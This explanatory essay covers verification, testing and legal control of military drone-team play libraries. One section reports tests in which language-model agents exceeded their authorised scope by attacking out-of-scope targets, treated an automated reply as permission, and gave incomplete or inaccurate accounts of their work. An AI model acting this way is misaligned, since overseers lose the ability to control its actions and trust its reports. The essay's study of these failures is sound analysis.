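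Arkin's group demonstrated the governor in simulations, including one based on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan in which American forces held their fire against Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. This is a favorable case for the governor because a cemetery is a fixed place that a map can mark as protected.

Critics, including the British roboticist Noel Sharkey, objected that robots could not reliably tell fighters from civilians. The governor relies on labels from other software, so if the vision software labels a farmer with a shovel as a fighter with a rifle, the attack can pass every test. Critics also objected to the second test because someone has to choose the numerical limit on civilian harm in advance, while proportionality requires judging each case. Arkin answered that soldiers also kill unlawfully, sometimes out of fear or anger, and that a robot that doesn't need to protect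 itself can wait longer before it fires. He wanted robots to do better than soldiers before anyone deployed them, and did not claim they already could.

The seriousness of the objections depends on the governor's role. If a person must approve every attack and the governor can only veto, a mislabeled farmer is no worse off than without it, and some vetoes will save lives. If the governor's approval replaces the person's, the critics' first objection is decisive until recognition becomes much better. Even when a person must approve every attack, an operator who has seen the governor block bad ones may start to treat the lack of a veto as clearance, just as operators stop checking automation that usually works.

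### Do language-model agents keep to an order?

The closest evidence on whether drone teams would respect a commander's unstated wishes comes from tests of language-model agents, programs in which a model carries out long computer tasks with little supervision. Their developers, like commanders, need a subordinate to finish the job without exceeding its authority. Nobody has published comparable tests of drone teams.

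OpenAI had planned to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain also faulted how the model reported its work to users, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model could continue a task without asking permission and use outside tools even when that was unsafe. It had also become better at not giving up before finishing a task. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its limits with letting it push through obstacles.

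Armies also want junior officers to accomplish the mission while respecting its limits, and call this disciplined initiative. The shelved model suggests that an agent may get worse at respecting those limits as training makes it better at finishing the mission.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured how often GPT-6 Astra exceeded its limits in simulated security tests with OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks turned off. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI then rewrote the instructions to include a limit they had left unstated, that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. The model still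 occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning described the reply as probably automated. Asking the commander for permission is therefore a safeguard only if the software can tell a person's consent from an automated acknowledgement. In a drone team, conventional code should release an action only when the operator approves that specific action, and never because of a reply in ordinary language.

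AISI warned that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. OpenAI's own *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports more favorable results, rating the model better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. Both findings may be right, since ordinary coding gives an agent few reasons to attack anyone, while a security test directs it to look for ways to break into systems. A military mission against an active enemy looks more like the security test. OpenAI also cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

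Models handle conflicting instructions best when the instructions are clearly ranked. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99 percent of users' attempts to override a developer's higher-ranking instructions. It also resisted 99.79 percent of malicious instructions hidden in material it was reading, up from 96.23 percent. That matters for drone software that reads signs or intercepted messages, because an enemy could plant instructions in them. But in the bridge order, the same commander wants the vehicles to stay hidden and to report quickly, and neither goal outranks the other. As with the network rules, the commander has to set the balance in advance, or the planner has to ask.

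Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* summarizes OpenAI's advice to developers, which includes a workable rule for when the model should ask the user a question. The model should make reasonable assumptions that it can reverse, state them, and keep working. It should ask if the scope changes substantially, if it can't proceed, or if the user has a decision to make, and it should check before any destructive or irreversible step. While it waits for an answer, it can continue with work that doesn't depend on it.

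For the bridge, the rule lets the drones choose an orbit and change it later without approval. They would need approval to fly close enough for someone to hear them, because detection would ruin the mission and cannot be undone. The designers would have to mark such steps as irreversible in the task model, since a drone's flight data can look the same over a village as over a forest, even if someone in the village has heard it.

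### Where the comparison fails

Language-model agents and military planning software tend to fail in opposite ways. The playbook's planner could combine only the tasks in its model, so it could not invent a new kind of action. Its typical failure is Plan A, which follows the order literally but misses its purpose. An agent with general tools can make the same mistake, but it can also reach the goal in a way nobody thought to forbid. The AISI results are therefore relevant to orchestrators that let a model write programs or choose its own tools, but hardly relevant to those that use a model only to translate speech into a play from a fixed list.

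A planner that treats the river as a constraint discards every route that crosses it, whereas telling a language model to "stay east of the river" only makes a crossing less likely. A system that uses both should therefore enforce boundaries, time limits and weapon locks in the planner or the flight controls, where the model can't change them. Such limits are easier to enforce with aircraft than with software, because a line on a map is much clearer than the edge of a computer network. For the same reason, the percentages from the software tests don't carry over to drones.

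Another weakness of the comparison with human subordinates is that a commander learns over months how a lieutenant reads orders and whether the lieutenant admits to problems, while a software update can change both overnight. In October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, was more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope and to disclose what had blocked it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, matched GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported its work. A brigade that relied on such a model to report trouble at the ford would have to retest its reporting after every update.

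## Testing and verifying a library of plays

Retesting a system after every update helps only if someone has written down what each play must do. The overwatch play must keep a drone watching the bridge until the end time. It must do so for every bridge, team size and end time it accepts, including combinations its designers never tried. It must also work alongside other plays. If an area search takes two of the four overwatch drones, both plays may work as designed and still leave the bridge unwatched. When a drone crashes or a radio link fails, the other drones must respond in a way the operator could have predicted.

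Miller and colleagues promised much of this for the early playbook architecture. They listed "provably correct plans" as the planner's output and "provably safe reactions" as the event handler's. To prove a plan correct, the planner had to show that the plan achieved its top-level task in the model without running out of fuel, time or aircraft. Proving reactions safe is much harder because the event handler acts during the flight, so the proof must cover whatever the enemy, the weather or the aircraft might do next, and how quickly.

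### Proofs about a model

Robert Goldman, who did much of the work on the first playbook's planning software, later led a project that shows what such proofs require. Goldman, Bryce and colleagues (2018) joined the playbook to CIRCA, software that builds controllers from a description of their goals and dangers, in *HyCIRCA*. *Circa* explains that CIRCA separates the planning software, which can take an unpredictable amount of time, from a simple program that carries out reactions by fixed deadlines.

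The designer lists everything that can change the situation: the aircraft's own actions, outside events, and processes that take time. Some of these changes lead to a state marked as failure. CIRCA plans as if anything bad that can happen will happen at the worst possible moment. It chooses an action for each situation, then uses model checking to search every sequence of events the model allows for any that end in failure. If one does, the checker returns it, and CIRCA revises the decision that caused the failure.

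Timing is a large part of the proof. Suppose a missile takes at least 12 seconds to arrive and the evasive response needs 3 seconds to work. The launch may come just after the software has checked for one, so the checks must be less than 9 seconds apart. CIRCA calculates these intervals and fits all the checks into a repeating loop. Plays that are safe alone can be unsafe together. If one play's checks take 6 seconds and another's take 4, a loop that runs both takes 10 seconds and may detect the launch too late. When one drone detects the threat and another responds, the message between them must also fit within the 12 seconds, and a lost link breaks the guarantee unless the plan includes a response to losing contact.

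A safe controller can still be useless. Goldman and colleagues once gave CIRCA a model of an aircraft whose landing gear could fail beyond repair. It quickly found a perfectly safe plan, which was to stay on the runway. The specification of a play must therefore include what the play has to achieve. HyCIRCA can state such goals in temporal logic, a notation for when things must be true. For the overwatch play, one requirement might be

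G≤T (*lost* → F≤60 *seen*)

G≤T means "always, until time T", and F≤60 means "at some point within 60 seconds". The formula requires that, throughout the night, whenever the team loses sight of the bridge, some drone has it in view again within a minute. Goldman and colleagues worked out how to check requirements of this form, as well as requirements for sequence, avoidance and repeated visits.

The number of possible situations limits this kind of verification. If each drone can be in ten situations, four drones have 10,000 combinations and twelve have a trillion, even before the model includes speed, fuel or wind. Goldman and colleagues found that building controllers with a full model of continuous motion was practical only for small systems. They therefore built the controller with a simplified model of timing and ran the detailed check afterward. That check uses approximate arithmetic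 that errs only on the side of caution. A controller that passes is safe in the model, but one that fails may be unsafe only if conditions change slightly, which is probably reason enough to reject the play.

All of these proofs depend on the model being accurate. At Fort Campbell, RISE's virtual model was missing trees, and routes through them would have passed a proof based on that model.

### Behavior trees

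A behavior tree is a common way to write a play so that people can read and test its parts. Game developers popularized it for computer-controlled characters, and roboticists adopted it. The software runs through the tree several times a second, and each branch it runs returns success, failure or "still running". A sequence node runs its branches in order and stops if one fails, while a fallback node runs them until one succeeds.

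In an overwatch play, the top node could be a fallback with three branches. The first keeps the camera on the bridge as long as the battery is above 30 percent and the link works. If that branch fails, the second hands the watch to a relief drone. If no relief drone is available, the third sends the drone home. The tree shows what happens when the battery runs low. Because all branches report in the same way, testers can check one separately or replace it.

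Branches that pass their tests separately can still fail when combined. If the battery reading wavers around 30 percent, the drone may keep switching between watching the bridge and handing over. The tree also depends on accurate reports from its branches. If the camera software reports success while the camera is pointed at the wrong bridge, the fallback never starts.

### How many runs are enough

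Simulation can test the complete system, including parts that nobody can describe in logic, but the number of cases grows quickly. If a library has 30 plays, slightly more than the 25 in IMPACT's later version, and each play has five settings with four possible values each, then each play has 4⁵ = 1,024 versions and the library has 30,720. If an operator runs two different plays at once, there are 435 possible pairs, each with 1,024 × 1,024 combinations of settings, which makes about 456 million cases.

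A 20-minute mission simulated at 100 times real speed takes 12 seconds. Running every case once would take 1,000 computers about two months. Simulating the loss of each of twelve vehicles at each of ten moments in every case would take the same computers about 21 years.

Testers can run fewer cases by covering every pair of setting values instead of every full combination. Two plays with ten settings between them then need fewer than 30 runs, and all 435 pairs of plays need about 13,000. These runs find faults that depend on any two settings, such as a low altitude and a large team, but can miss a fault that also needs a third, such as a short reporting interval.

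Testing a play once in a given case shows little about how often it fails there. If a play fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A play that fails 1 percent of the time therefore has about a 4.9 percent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, so 300 clean runs support, at 95 percent confidence, only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 percent.

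| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A 1 percent failure rate is high for a commander who calls ten plays per mission, because about one mission in ten would include a failure. If one of the 300 runs fails, testers need about 470 runs in total, with no further failures, to support the same claim. Goldman and colleagues describe similar bounds on the number of simulated runs needed to show that a plan meets a safety threshold.

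The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble the missions. Three hundred successful runs in light wind are almost no evidence of how a play will perform in a gale, and an enemy will look for the conditions that the testers left out. Field tests include some conditions that simulators omit, such as the radio dead zones at Fort Campbell, but few programs could afford 300 field tests for each play.

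### A trusted controller in reserve

Testing will miss some failures, so run-time assurance guards against them during the mission. It uses a capable controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple one that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them. At each check, the monitor calculates whether the vehicle could break a limit before the simple controller could prevent it. If so, the simple controller takes over.

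Suppose a drone flying at 20 meters per second must not cross a river. The monitor checks its position every half second, the switch takes another half second, and the drone can brake at 4 meters per second squared. It then needs

20 × (0.5 + 0.5) + 20² / (2 × 4) = 70 meters

to stop, so the monitor has to act at least 70 meters from the river. Wind adds to that distance. If jamming puts the drone's reported position 100 meters too far from the river, the drone will already be 30 meters past the bank when the monitor reacts.

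CIRCA has a similar fallback. When no plan can prevent every failure, a later version leaves the least likely ones out of the plan and monitors for them in flight. If one of them occurs, such as a landing gear failure, the aircraft can circle the airport while the software works out a new plan.

The backup behavior needs to be tested with the whole team. Hovering or flying home may be safe for one drone, but four drones that lose their links at once and return to the same point at the same altitude can collide. Switching to the backup also usually ends the play, so run-time assurance can keep every drone east of the river but leave the bridge unwatched.

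### What learned components change

Many plays now include software that learned its behavior from examples, such as a program that recognizes trucks in video. Nobody can write a formula for which pixels make up a truck, so a model checker has no specification to check the recognizer against. Designers can instead assume that the recognizer may return any answer at any moment, much as CIRCA handles an engine that may or may not start. A proof that the drones stay east of the river then holds even if the recognizer is always wrong, but this method cannot prove that the drones will report only trucks.

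| Method | What it can establish | With a learned component in the play |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | No modeled sequence of events breaks the rule | The proof must allow for any output the component might produce |
| Building a controller from a specification | The controller meets the specification in the model | The specification can cover responses to the component's output, but not whether the output is right |
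| Behavior tree | The order of steps and the response to a reported failure | A confident wrong answer counts as success |
| Simulation | A limit on the failure rate in the conditions sampled | Retraining makes the earlier runs weak evidence |
| Run-time assurance | A measurable limit holds while the sensors and backup work | It can contain a learned controller, but not errors in learned software that supplies its measurements |

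Run-time assurance is the most useful of these for a learned component that steers, because the monitor needs only data on the vehicle's position and how it can stop. It is much less useful for a component that recognizes targets, because no simple trusted controller can detect that an ambulance has been misidentified as a truck.

### The Pentagon's testing rules

US Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it applies to plays that use these weapons but not to plays for unarmed drones. The first version, issued in 2012, aimed to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the causes of failure it named included coding errors, degraded communications and problems in the interaction between people and machines. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reports that the January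 2023 update left the core of the directive unchanged.

DoD Directive 3000.09 requires developers to verify the hardware and software and to test the system in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. After later changes, they must repeat earlier tests (regression testing) to confirm that the safety features still work. People must also be able to intervene if the weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, according to AGORA's summary, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The directive does not specify a number of test runs or an acceptable failure rate. Regression testing is demanding for a playbook because each new play interacts with all the others, so adding one play to a library of 30 creates 30 new pairs to test.

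A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. A late September report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, *미·러 주도로 빠진 'AI 무기 안전장치'…유엔 자율무기 규제 '후퇴' 논란*, gives the deadline as 90 days and says the new text was not yet public. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write testing criteria into law and create a repository of failures and near misses, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the Pentagon would have to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. The committee made the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent testing office, responsible for ensuring that weapons work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's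 funding by two-thirds.

The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, called for testing to continue after a system is bought. This suits playbooks, since their software keeps changing after delivery. In a guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense (2025) told testers to examine emergent behavior, human-machine teaming and whether operators trust a system as much as it deserves.

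Practice is less consistent. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials had identified risks in using their projects in operations. This is partly good news, since testing is supposed to find risks. But three of the ten did not know whether anyone would monitor their projects after deployment. That is more worrying for plays because, after testing, service records are the main way to find failures that occur once in a few thousand calls.

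The Pentagon also wants faster approvals. A 2026 memorandum on defenses against drones, described in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, treats delay as an operational risk. It bars the services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If the Pentagon extended that rule to playbooks, somebody would have to decide whether a new play is a material change, and the count of pairs suggests that it often is.

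### Plays that a language model writes

Playbooks have always composed some plans on the spot. In flight experiments for DARPA's Heterogenous Urban Robot Teams program, playbook software replanned in under a second for teams of up to six aircraft. But that planner could combine only steps from its task model, so testers could study the task model once and rely on it afterward. A language model that writes programs is not limited to a fixed set of steps. Even one restricted to 20 approved functions could produce 3.2 million different five-step sequences, not counting the choice of parameters such as altitude.

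Statistical testing also gives weaker evidence about plays written by a model. Three hundred runs without a failure are evidence about one fixed play. A new play has no test record, and the same order may produce a different program next time. Developers can measure how often the model writes good plays, as UAV-SwarmAgent did, but a high average does not identify the bad ones.

Pentagon rules that took effect in September 2026 require developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified input and require a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rules address software teams, which have time to review code, whereas an operator watching a truck drive away does not.

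Software could do part of the review before launch. At 12 seconds a run, 100 computers could simulate a new play 300 times in 36 seconds. Those runs need a standard for success, and if the same model writes both the play and the test, a misreading of "east" as "west" will pass. Conventional code should check the runs against a standard taken from the structured task that the operator confirmed. A unit can also save the generated plays that worked, have testers run them against the rest of the library, and add the ones that pass, so that next time the model only has to select a play by name.

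## Human judgment when a play uses force

Even when a library of plays passes every test, it may be unclear who decided to attack. The software's choice of drone or orbit normally harms nobody in an overwatch play, but the same kind of choice may determine who is killed when a play ends in a weapon strike. The final stages of the Pentagon's orchestrator challenge point toward such strike plays.

Whether calling a play counts as a human decision to attack depends on how much the call settles. Suppose a brigade commander has six armed drones and wants to fly helicopters past enemy missile launchers. The commander could give any of three orders.

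| | Named target | Class of target in an area | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Destroy the launcher at this position | Destroy missile launchers in this 5-by-5-kilometer area | Keep air defenses from firing on the helicopters along this route |
| Time | Within 10 minutes | For the next two hours | Until the helicopters have passed |
| Weapons | One | Up to four | Up to six |
| Abort | If a civilian vehicle is within 100 meters | Same | Same |
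| Left to the software | Route, approach and aiming point | Which objects are launchers, which to attack and when | All of that, and whether to attack at all or only jam the radars |

When an order names a target, a person has chosen the object and the software delivers the weapon. When an order covers an area, the person has chosen only a description of the target, and nobody may know yet whether any launcher in the area fits it. When an order states a goal, the commander has not decided whether to attack, because jamming might be enough. The first playbook prototype likewise let its planner decide whether a simulated mission would attack the air defenses, though the leader could read the plan before approving it.

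The size of the area also affects what the drones hit. If the area contains three launchers and 60 civilian trucks, and the software recognizes 95 percent of launchers but mistakes 2 percent of trucks for launchers, it will on average pick out 2.85 launchers and 1.2 trucks, so about 30 percent of its targets will be trucks. If the commander doubles the area and adds 60 trucks but no launchers, that share rises to about 46 percent with the same software. The abort condition offers little protection, because the software has classed these trucks as launchers, not as civilian vehicles.

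### Directive 3000.09

Under US Directive 3000.09, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version kept this standard from the 2012 original, and Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association criticized the Pentagon for leaving "appropriate" undefined. The vagueness is deliberate. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the right level of judgment changes with the setting. The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that this phrase did not appear anywhere in Pentagon policy.

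The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous system, such as a drone that waits for a click before each strike, is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised system, such as a drone that strikes unless the operator objects within 30 seconds, lets a person step in and stop it, but it still counts as autonomous because it can attack without the person's input.

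By these definitions, the named-target order is semi-autonomous. The goal order is autonomous unless the planner submits its chosen targets for approval. Whether the area order is semi-autonomous depends on what counts as a specific target group. The directive's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels, whereas "missile launchers in this area" describes a type of object. "The battery that fired at 02:10" would probably qualify as a specific target group.

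Even when a commander selects a particular group of targets, the group may break up before the attack. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks that might have belonged to the formation.

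The classification matters because an autonomous weapon normally needs approval from senior civilian officials and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before development and again before fielding. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that a standing working group supports this review. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), exempt systems include supervised ones that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones by attacking objects, not people. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, notes that senior officials can also waive the review for urgent military need.

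This review process fits playbooks poorly because officials review weapon systems, but an operator's menu may determine whether a drone chooses its own targets. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones could plausibly carry out a whole attack by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. Such a drone is semi-autonomous because of its settings and the unit's procedures, so adding an area play to the unit's library could move it into the autonomous category without any change to the aircraft.

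The 2023 text was still the latest public version in late September 2026, although the White House had ordered a rewrite. Just Security argued in July that the Pentagon should specify how tightly bounded a target group must be, and how the definitions apply when the autonomy lies in a network of connected systems instead of a single weapon. The second question applies to orchestrators, since an orchestrator is a network of that kind.

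Meanwhile, the Pentagon had changed its targeting doctrine without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes an April 2026 chapter that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, humans initiate actions today, but the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true because the chapter concerns the future, but a playbook that followed the doctrine's future version would start plays without a human calling them.

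### The call as the decision

Supporters of delegated attacks point out that commanders already order attacks without choosing each target. A brigade commander can order a company to destroy the enemy armor in a valley by dawn. Air commanders open "kill boxes", areas where pilots may attack enemy targets without further clearance. In both cases, people still regard the commander as having decided on the attack.

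Some weapons have selected their own targets for decades. Israel's Harpy drone, which searches for radar transmitters and dives into them, dates from the early 1990s. Homing torpedoes find ships after launch. A well-bounded play may give a person more control than these weapons do, because the person calling it can set the area, the time limit, the number of weapons and the conditions for aborting the attack.

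There is also a legal argument, based on the Pentagon's law of war manual, which takes the position that the rules on attacks bind people, not weapons. The directive likewise requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. On this view, the person who calls the play makes the legal judgment when calling it, much as an artillery officer does before firing a shell that takes 40 seconds to land. The officer is judged on what was reasonable to believe when firing, even if a car turns the corner while the shell is in the air.

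The military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher extended this reasoning to proportionality in 2013. They accepted that a machine could not weigh military advantage against civilian lives, but argued that people could do this beforehand and set a conservative limit on harm for each kind of target. The limit is then a human judgment about a category of attacks. Russia's delegation went further in September 2026, telling other governments that autonomous weapons could reduce harm and needed no new restrictions.

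The company in the valley has a broad order, but its soldiers judge every shot. If they find a school bus among the tanks, they hold their fire, even though the order didn't mention buses. The law also requires them to refuse a clearly unlawful order. The torpedo has no judgment, but it runs for minutes in water where few civilian ships are likely to be. Drones under a two-hour order covering 25 square kilometers have nearly as much freedom as the company but as little judgment as the torpedo. The comparison with preset weapons is convincing for the named target, but for an area order only while the area is small, the time is short and the class of target is hard to confuse with anything else.

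### A decision about each attack

The rival view is that a person must judge the particular attack and its circumstances. The British campaign group Article 36 popularized the phrase "meaningful human control" for this requirement in 2013. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), guardian of the treaties that protect war victims, gives the underlying reason in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026): people who use autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or where and when.

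A person who calls a play without knowing what the drones will strike may have trouble meeting the legal duties that apply to an attack. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" they expect. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of these duties. Lawyers who want a person to decide on each attack argue that an advantage can hardly be concrete when nobody knows which object the drones will hit or what stands beside it.

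However, proposals for human control do not always include human approval of every strike. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked governments for two additional rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The other would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

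The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that briefly carries troops. The bus is a lawful target while it carries them, but may be back in ordinary service when the weapon strikes. A tank does not change status like this, so a judgment about tanks as a class stays valid longer. People can change status even faster than the bus, since a fighter who surrenders or falls wounded becomes protected at once. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of violating the law.

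For the brigade, these two rules might allow the area order against launchers if its limits were tight enough and its effects predictable. They would rule out the same order against "enemy fighters". They would also rule it out against "trucks carrying ammunition", because a truck is a military target only while its use makes it one. The two camps therefore disagree less about launchers than their slogans suggest.

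The stricter view is weak because one "attack" can include many strikes. In law, a barrage of 50 shells against several positions can be a single attack, and Britain and several other members of the protocol declared on joining that they would assess the advantage from an attack as a whole, not from its separate parts. A commander could therefore say that the entire area order is one attack, and that calling the play was the decision about it. Someone who wants a decision about each strike has to argue for it on other grounds, such as the value of reassessing the situation before someone is killed.

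### Time, change and approval

Even a good decision to strike goes out of date when the target moves. If launchers stay in one place for 30 minutes on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment, the chance that one is still there after *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/30). That is 72 percent after 10 minutes, 51 percent after 20 and 2 percent after two hours. If the tanks in Just Security's 20-minute example moved at the same rate, a drone that flew to a recorded position and struck whatever was there would have only a 51 percent chance of finding the tank still in place.

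A drone that looks again and strikes only a launcher does much better, which favors the bounded play. But a second look at the target does not update the commander's judgment about its surroundings. A road that was empty when the commander checked at 02:00 may have farmers driving to market on it at 04:00. The drone's abort condition covers civilian vehicles but not families walking beside them. The time limit should therefore depend on how quickly the surroundings change, and might be hours in a desert but only minutes in a town.

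A surrender or ceasefire can also make an order invalid after it is given. The duty to cancel an attack applies when the change becomes apparent, but a commander who has lost the link to a drone cannot see the change. Pilots lose contact too, but they can recognize a white flag even if the briefing did not mention one. The Pentagon's directive partly addresses this problem by requiring autonomous weapons to stay within the time, area and other limits their commanders intended. If they cannot, they must stop or ask for new instructions, but a drone can follow these rules only for limits it can measure.

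Approving several strikes with one click carries more risk than approving one. If each of ten strikes has a 5 percent chance of hitting the wrong object, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong strike is about 40 percent. An operator who judges each strike acceptable may overlook this combined risk.

Each strike in the bundle can also bring less military advantage than the one before. Once three destroyed launchers have opened the route, a fourth on the far side of the area may no longer threaten the helicopters. A risk to a nearby farmhouse that was acceptable for the first launcher may be excessive for the fourth, but a play authorized to use "up to four" weapons would still attack it. The goal order is better here because it ends when the helicopters have passed. Assessing the attack as a whole does not solve this problem, because the commander would then have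 to add up the civilian harm as well as the advantage.

Requiring a person to confirm each strike can address all of these problems because the operator judges the current picture, but how well it works depends on the operator's attention. In the MIT experiment on adjustable weights, three participants approved strikes that the rules of engagement forbade. Twelve requests in ten minutes would leave 50 seconds for each, including the time to find the right video. Without a radio link, a vehicle cannot request confirmation at all.

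Designers could require confirmation only when the facts have changed since the commander's decision. A drone might request it if ten minutes have passed since a person last viewed the target, if a targeted launcher has joined others, or if anyone is within 200 meters. The drone would hold fire if no one answered, and some launchers would be lost because they drove off while it waited. Under the waiting calculation used in Electric Elves, the office system, the software would at some point decide for itself, but a designer can forbid that for strikes, so that silence never counts as consent. A commander who expects jamming would then have to choose between losing some launchers and approving more in advance.

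### Who answers for a wrong strike

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever software they use. Individual responsibility is harder to settle. Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but a drone cannot commit a crime, so prosecutors would have to look at the commander's own order and knowledge. A commander who called a play in order to kill civilians would be guilty in the ordinary way. One who called the area order knowing that nearly a third of the targets would be trucks was at least reckless, but the International Criminal Court generally requires intent or knowledge. If nobody had measured the error rate, the commander could truthfully deny knowing it. In Just Security's example of the scattered tanks, it is unclear whether or how the law would hold the commander responsible for unlawful strikes.

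Several people shape a strike, although only one of them calls it. A designer writes the play, a tester passes it, a senior officer allows its use and an operator fills in the blanks. An interface can at least make those contributions visible. IMPACT's framework recorded every click, and investigators could use a similar log to see which limits the operator had set and which came from the software. Default values matter most here. In RISE, the OFFSET system at Fort Campbell, an operator could leave a scan at its default of five drones without harm, but if an operator leaves the number of weapons at a default of four, the designer has in effect chosen that number. A play that uses force could leave the target, area, time limit and number of weapons blank, so that it cannot start until a person fills them in.

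### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Starting in 2024, a group of government experts met for 30 days over three years to draft elements of a possible agreement, and it adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said at a preparatory meeting that the agreed elements include a characterization of the weapons, a requirement for human judgment and control, and measures on responsibility (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript).

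The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft that the group later revised, characterized a lethal autonomous weapons system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. That could cover an orchestrator and its drones together, even if each drone attacks only the targets the orchestrator assigns to it.

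The final text was weaker than the drafts. It lost their references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, a loss that Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames on Russia and the United States, among others. The ICRC had asked governments in August to keep these references, and a commander would need a system with those properties to foresee what an area order will do. Austria's delegate complained of fundamental last-minute changes.

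The remaining wording is also open to disagreement. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegation said that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not mean constant direct control over a weapon. Russia wants each state to decide how to exercise control. Under readings like these, calling a play with well-defined limits could provide enough human control and judgment.

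By August, over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. But the CCW works by consensus, so a few states can block what most others want.

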